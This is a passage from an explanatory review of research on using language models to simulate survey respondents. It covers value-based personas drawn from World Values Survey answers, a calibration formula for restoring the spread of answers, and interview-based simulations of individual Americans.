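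The decision models had this problem in practice. Drawing answers from their probabilities brought the distribution of answers close to the human one, but it made the pattern of correlations worse for all 14 models, and by more than half for seven of them. Taking a rounded average for each person instead preserved more of the correlations but lost much of the spread of answers.

### Personas built from what people said

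If demographic facts are such a poor guide to what people are like, the natural response is to give the model better information. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real World Values Survey respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They turned each answer into a short description of what the person values, then asked 12 models to answer other survey questions as that person.

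The study covered ten countries, nine of which lie at the edges of the cultural map. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted the country's averages better than prompts that gave a country's name or demographic facts. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly. Adding a nationality to a value persona made a modest difference, whereas in Wang's study the country's name accounted for nearly all of the effect.

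The simulated answers still had too little spread, so Abels and colleagues adjusted them. Simply flattening the probabilities would distort the averages. A persona who averages 4.5 on a five-point scale has more room below than above, so flattening pulls her toward the middle. They used this formula instead:

q_k ∝ p_k^{1/T} · exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option *k*, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and q_k is the adjusted probability. A larger *T* flattens the probabilities, and β shifts them to restore the original average. The researchers chose *T* using human answers to the other questions, and the adjusted spread came much closer to the human one. But the adjustment works on one question at a time, so it can't correct the correlations between questions.

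Abels and colleagues say that their method does not necessarily predict individuals' answers accurately. They compared it only with other prompts. Someone with ten answers from each respondent could use a regression to predict the rest, and Wang's results and the Lithuanian audit are reasons to compare the method with such a regression. However, Abels and colleagues cite an American study in which prompts with information about values predicted averages better than standard machine-learning methods did.

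A sample of value personas has a realistic mix of values because the researchers copied that mix from a survey. The model's contribution is to infer a person's other opinions from the ones she has already given. Its knowledge of which opinions tend to occur together is useful, but we could not use it to work out how many people in Ghana hold which values if nobody had surveyed them.

Interviews provide still more information about each person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and tested them on survey questions. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers compared each simulation's accuracy with how closely the person matched their own answers two weeks later. According to Wang, simulations based on interviews or earlier survey answers reached 82% to 86% of that consistency.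 For someone who repeats 80% of her answers, the simulation would get about two thirds right. Simulations given only demographic facts did worse.
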